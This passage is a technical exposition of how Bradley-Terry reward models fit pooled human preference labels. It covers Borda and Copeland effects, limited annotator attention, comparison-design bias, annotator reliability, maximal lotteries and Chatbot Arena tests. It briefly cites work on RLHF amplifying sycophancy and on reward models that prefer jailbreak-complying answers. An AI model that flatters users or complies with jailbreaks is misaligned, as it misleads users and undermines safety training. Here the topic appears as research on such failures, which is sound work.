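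Sometimes the analyst can't observe the groups but can tell which labels came from the same person. In the mixed population above, an annotator who judged X and Y twice, independently, would give the same answer both times with probability 0.86, compared with 0.50 in the population where everyone's gap is −0.14. (Annotators remember their answers, so in practice the second question should be about a different pair.) The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that two comparisons per annotator can identify the whole distribution of annotator types under mild structural conditions. Asking each annotator to pick the best of three answers can also identify it, under separate conditions. Another survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), says that rankings of three or more responses are necessary, which seems too strong if the analyst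 can link an annotator's answers.

### Pooled labels and the Borda count

When annotators disagree about more than two alternatives, BTL training on their pooled labels ranks the alternatives exactly by *Borda score*, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning*. An alternative's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

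The theorem requires that the analyst know the exact pooled probabilities, which means unlimited data, and that each alternative have its own free reward. In the version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, every pair is equally likely to be compared, and a penalty on squared rewards keeps the fit finite. Halpern and colleagues allow some alternatives to come up more often than others, as long as the collector draws both members of a pair independently from the same distribution. The Borda score then uses that distribution too.

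The proof is short. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each reward is zero, so

$$\text{Borda}(i) = \mathbb E_{j}\big[\sigma(r_i - r_j)\big],$$

where $j$ is a randomly drawn alternative. In words, the fit reproduces each alternative's overall share of wins. The right side increases with $r_i$, so a higher Borda score always comes with a higher fitted reward.

If the BTL model holds, ranking answers by Borda score gives the same order as ranking them by true reward. Otherwise the two orders can differ, and the Borda ranking can depend on which other answers are in the dataset. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer W to X, 60% prefer W to Y, and 70% prefer X to Y. The Borda scores of W and X are 0.60 and 0.55, so W ranks first. If the dataset also includes two paraphrases of Y that annotators treat exactly like Y, W still scores 0.60, but X rises to (0.4 + 3 × 0.7)/4 =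 0.625 and overtakes W, even though 60% of annotators still prefer W to X.

Near-duplicates are common when a language model generates the responses. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closest to it, so that paraphrases share their influence. The analyst has to choose how to measure closeness.

The Borda score also does not reflect how much a choice matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot advises high-school students on university admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on pooled choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly and harms a minority badly. The researchers show that least-squares regression on numerical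 ratings would instead recover the average reward, provided people can give such ratings. They also point out that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences, because doing so can shift the ranking in their favour.

Developers often replace the individual labels on a pair with the majority's choice before fitting. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fit then follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. W stays first under this rule, with or without paraphrases. But the labels on every pair become unanimous, so they no longer contain information about the size of the reward differences.

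A reward model that cannot give each answer its own reward may reverse a unanimous preference. Suppose the reward is a multiple of an answer's length, and three answers have lengths 1, 2 and 9. Everyone prefers the longest answer to the other two, and the answer of length 1 to the answer of length 2. The fit gives length a positive weight because the two comparisons with the longest answer outweigh the third in the loss, so it ranks length 2 above length 1. Halpern and colleagues report that such failures can occur with a wide family of loss functions, including the BTL loss.

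### Limited attention

Even annotators who agree about what they want can produce misleading log-odds if they do not notice everything relevant. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ as

$$\ell_{ij} = \eta_{ij} + \beta_{ij}\,(R_i - R_j).$$

Here $R_i$ is the *deliberative reward*, the value the judge would assign after considering all the relevant information. The attention multiplier $\beta_{ij} \ge 0$ is small when the difference is hard to see, and the default $\eta_{ij}$ represents influences such as presentation order. A reward gap of 3 with a multiplier of 0.1 gives a choice probability of 0.574, and so does a gap of 0.3 with full attention. The first case might arise when the judge compares a correct answer with a fluent one that contains a well-hidden error.

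If the multiplier is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, limited attention only changes the unit of reward. A default can distort the fitted rewards further and still be undetectable from the data. Suppose judges add a bonus $b_i$ to each answer for its length. The log-odds are then $\beta(R_i - R_j) + b_i - b_j$, so the data pass the cycle test, but the fitted reward $\beta R_i + b_i$ includes the bonus.

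When the multiplier varies between pairs, usually no set of rewards fits the log-odds. Xing gives an example, separate from the running one, with three answers whose deliberative rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The log-odds are $e$ for A over B, $e$ for A over C and $5e$ for B over C, where $e$ is a small positive number. A majority prefers the better answer in every pair, but judges see the difference between B and C much more easily than the other two differences. The table gives the rewards from each spanning tree and from the full fit, with C's reward set to zero.

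| Pairs used | A | B | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and A–C | $e$ | 0 | A, then B and C tied |
| A–B and B–C | $6e$ | $5e$ | A, B, C |
| A–C and B–C | $e$ | $5e$ | B, A, C |
| All three, equally often | $2.67e$ | $3.33e$ | B, A, C |

If the BTL model held, all four rows would agree. An analyst who collected only one tree's pairs would see no problem. The full fit averages the three trees and ranks B above A, even though A wins their direct comparison, because B's large advantage over C also raises B relative to A. B has the higher Borda score in terms of the previous theorem.

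Xing's formula for the full fit is exact only for very small $e$, but the reversal also occurs at larger $e$. At $e = 0.4$, judges prefer A to B with probability 0.599. The exact fit gives A a reward of 0.98 and B a reward of 1.11, which implies that judges prefer A with probability 0.469.

Choices alone can't separate reward from attention, so a more flexible model does not solve the problem by itself. If each pair has a suitable multiplier and there are no defaults, any rewards that rank the three answers in the order A, B, C fit the example exactly. For instance, rewards of 100, 1 and 0 fit just as well as rewards of 2, 1 and 0. If each pair can also have its own default, any rewards fit, regardless of how they rank the answers.

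When judges are less attentive, it takes more labels to tell which of two answers is better, even if the analyst knows how attentive they are. The number needed grows as $1/(\beta^2\delta^2)$, where $\beta$ is attention and $\delta$ is the reward gap, so halving attention quadruples the number of labels. When attention is low, asking more people the same question is therefore a poor substitute for giving judges more time or pointing out the passage that needs checking.

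### How the comparison design changes the answer

The triangle is an instance of a general result. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee and colleagues prove that BTL training projects the true preferences onto the model. Let $p_{ij}$ be the true choice probability and $w_{ij}$ the share of all comparisons that fall on the pair. The average loss with unlimited data is then

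$$\text{constant} + \sum_{\text{pairs}} w_{ij}\, D\big(p_{ij} \,\|\, \sigma(r_i - r_j)\big), \qquad D(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The quantity $D$ is the KL divergence between two choice probabilities, and it is zero only when they are equal.

If some list of rewards reproduces every $p_{ij}$, all the divergences can be zero and the weights do not matter. The comparison design then affects only the precision of the estimates, as the earlier sections assumed. If no list of rewards reproduces every $p_{ij}$, training has to balance errors across pairs, and it gives more weight to errors on the pairs that judges compare more often. The rewards that the fit approaches then depend on the comparison design, even with unlimited labels.

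In Xing's triangle, the sum of the log-odds around the cycle differs from zero by $5e$. For small $e$, the fit divides this discrepancy among the three pairs in inverse proportion to how often judges compare them.

| A–B comparisons, relative to each other pair | Fitted reward of A minus B |
|---|---|
| Half as many | $-1.5e$ |
| Equally many | $-0.67e$ |
| Twice as many | 0 |
| Three times as many | $+0.29e$ |

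The judges are the same in every row, so the analyst's choice of pairs determines which answer ranks higher. An adaptive scheme that focuses on closely matched answers would compare A with B more often and might get the order right. A scheme that focuses on pairs with a clear favourite would make the error worse.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case in which the fit reverses a comparison between two groups of two responses each. The true log-odds between the groups favor the first group, but its fitted rewards are lower on average. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) finds a similar dependence on design when developers apply the BTL loss to a model that predicts the outcomes of actions. The predictions that minimize the loss depend on which outcomes the judge compares and how the judge responds,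 as well as on the true probabilities. Training can therefore make an initially accurate model less accurate.

A good fit also does not prove that judges share a common reward. Pukdee and colleagues show that the BTL model fits exactly whenever the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come from two independent sources, as in the simplified best-of-N sampling described earlier. If a developer took every chosen response from a strong language model and every rejected one from a weak model, the data would pass every cycle test even though no judge took part.

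### Annotators of unknown reliability

Suppose now that annotators share one reward but differ in how reliably they follow it. A common model gives annotator $k$ a reliability $\alpha_k$ and sets

$$P_k(i \succ j) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k (r_i - r_j)\big).$$

An annotator with reliability 1 follows the ordinary BTL model, one with reliability 0 chooses at random, and one with negative reliability tends to pick the worse answer. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fit this model to comparisons made by crowdworkers, some of whom click at random to earn money faster. Reliability acts as an inverse temperature, so choices again do not determine the scale of the rewards. Shejole and colleagues fix the scale by setting the root mean square of the centred rewards to one.

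*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions under which the data identify all rewards up to $r \to a r + b$ with $a \ne 0$, a change that turns the reliabilities $\alpha_k$ into $\alpha_k/a$. The comparisons by annotators with non-zero reliability must connect all the alternatives. The annotators must also be connected to one another, where two annotators are linked if they have both judged a pair of alternatives whose rewards differ.

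The second condition makes the annotators' units comparable. In the running example, suppose one annotator with reliability 1 compares A with B, and another with reliability 0.5 compares B with C. Their log-odds are 1 and 0.5, which could mean that the gap between B and C is smaller or that the second annotator is less reliable. If the second annotator also compares A with B, the log-odds are again 0.5, so the analyst can infer that this annotator is half as reliable as the first and that the two gaps are equal.

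Since $a$ may be negative, the data do not determine the sign of the reward differences. Rewards of 0, −1, −2 and −3 fit as well as 0, 1, 2 and 3 if reliable and adversarial annotators swap roles. Setting the largest reliability to 1 in absolute value fixes the scale but not the sign. Hosseini and colleagues assume that reliable annotators outnumber adversarial ones and start training with all rewards equal and all annotators equally trusted, so that the majority determines the direction in which the rewards first move.

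In simulations with three reliable annotators and one adversary, this method found the right direction in all 200 runs. With one reliable annotator and three adversaries, it found the wrong direction in all 200. Starting from large random rewards instead gave the right direction in only 36% of runs with a reliable majority. The analyst could determine the direction from a few comparisons with known answers, without assuming that most annotators are reliable.

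The model treats disagreement as unreliability, which can be a serious mistake. On the pair X and Y from the mixture example, it fits perfectly if the second group has a reliability of −0.5 relative to the first. Because the pooled labels favour Y, a method that follows the initial majority would keep Y ahead and count the first group's votes for X as evidence for Y, even though nobody in that group was careless or dishonest. Reversing labels makes sense for an annotator who misread the instructions, but not for one with different values.

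In the Crowd-BT model, which Shejole and colleagues compare with theirs, a careless annotator reports the opposite of an ordinary BTL choice with a fixed probability, however large the reward gap. If that probability is 10%, inverting the BTL formula gives estimates of 0.78, 1.42 and 1.83 for true gaps of 1, 2 and 3. Large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones, so multiplying the estimates by a constant cannot correct them.

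### Richer models

Correcting any of these failures requires information that pooled choices lack, but some of it is easy to collect. Recording who gave each label makes it possible to stratify the data and estimate each judge's reliability. Decision times help to separate near-ties from differences that judges failed to see. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target orientation. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time contained 0.035 bits. The effect of a given difference on the log-odds also varied sixfold between people, so unequal temperatures are a realistic concern. However, judging the angle of a bar is much simpler than judging an essay, and people may also decide quickly because they have not looked carefully.

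Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, which estimates a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single number. On a dataset that mixes judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, the method detected the conflict between the two criteria. Scoring answers cautiously where the range was wide also made the reward model much less likely to prefer answers that comply with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The range is a useful warning sign, but pooled choices do not identify the distribution of rewards without further assumptions, so the estimate depends partly on the form the analyst assumes for that distribution.

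### Targets that need no reward

Another response is to drop the reward and work directly with the choice probabilities. A *maximal lottery* picks answers at random, with probabilities set so that its answer is preferred at least half the time, on average, to the answer from any other lottery. If a majority prefers one answer to each of the others, the maximal lottery always picks that answer. It therefore picks A in Xing's triangle and W in the Borda example, where the BTL fits go wrong.

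When majorities form a cycle, the maximal lottery randomizes over several answers. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with 0.8, and C beats A with 0.6. The lottery then picks A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. *Nash learning from human feedback* applies the same idea to language models by training a policy whose responses are preferred at least half the time against those of any other policy.

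These methods do not recover the intensity of preferences either. In the mixture example, Y wins 53.6% of choices, so a maximal lottery picks Y although X has the higher mean reward. They do guarantee a better average reward in the worst case. Halpern and colleagues report worst-case results for annotators who each follow the BTL model with rewards between 0 and 1 and a temperature of $1/\eta$. Without a penalty for drift, the best possible average reward can be about $\eta$ times what BTL training achieves when $\eta$ is large. The worst-case ratio for Nash learning is about $\eta/2$, and no method that receives only one comparison per annotator can guarantee a lower ratio.

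This approach leaves no reward differences, so a developer can't weigh an improvement at one prompt against an improvement at another, or against the cost of obtaining it. The learner also has to model every pair's probability separately, which loses the reduction from $n(n-1)/2$ numbers to $n-1$ that made the BTL model attractive.

### How wrong the model is in practice

How much these departures from the model matter depends on their size, which is small in some important data. Xing tested the BTL model on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. Dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 language models. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the weighted sum of squared log-odds, while sampling noise alone would give 2.5% on average. The test rejected the BTL model at the 1% level, consistent with Makur and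 Singh's earlier rejections on similar data.

However, after a rough correction for noise, the best BTL fit lost only about 0.0013 bits per vote. An error of about two percentage points in an evenly matched pair's choice probability would produce the same loss. The loss in the triangle with $e = 0.4$ is 0.06 bits, more than forty times as large. The evidence that the Arena data deviate from BTL at all also weakens if ties count as half a win for each side ($p = 0.06$).

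The BTL model is a reasonable approximation for ranking whole language models from Arena votes. But these votes average over many prompts and people, which can hide strong disagreement about particular answers. They also cannot reveal default preferences, such as a general preference for longer answers, because those fit the model perfectly. The Arena result is therefore weak evidence that the model holds for single responses to contested or hard-to-check prompts. An analyst who needs reward differences for such responses should at least keep annotator identities and refit the rewards with different weights on the pairs. If the order of two answers changes with the weights, the labels do not support a single reward difference between them.
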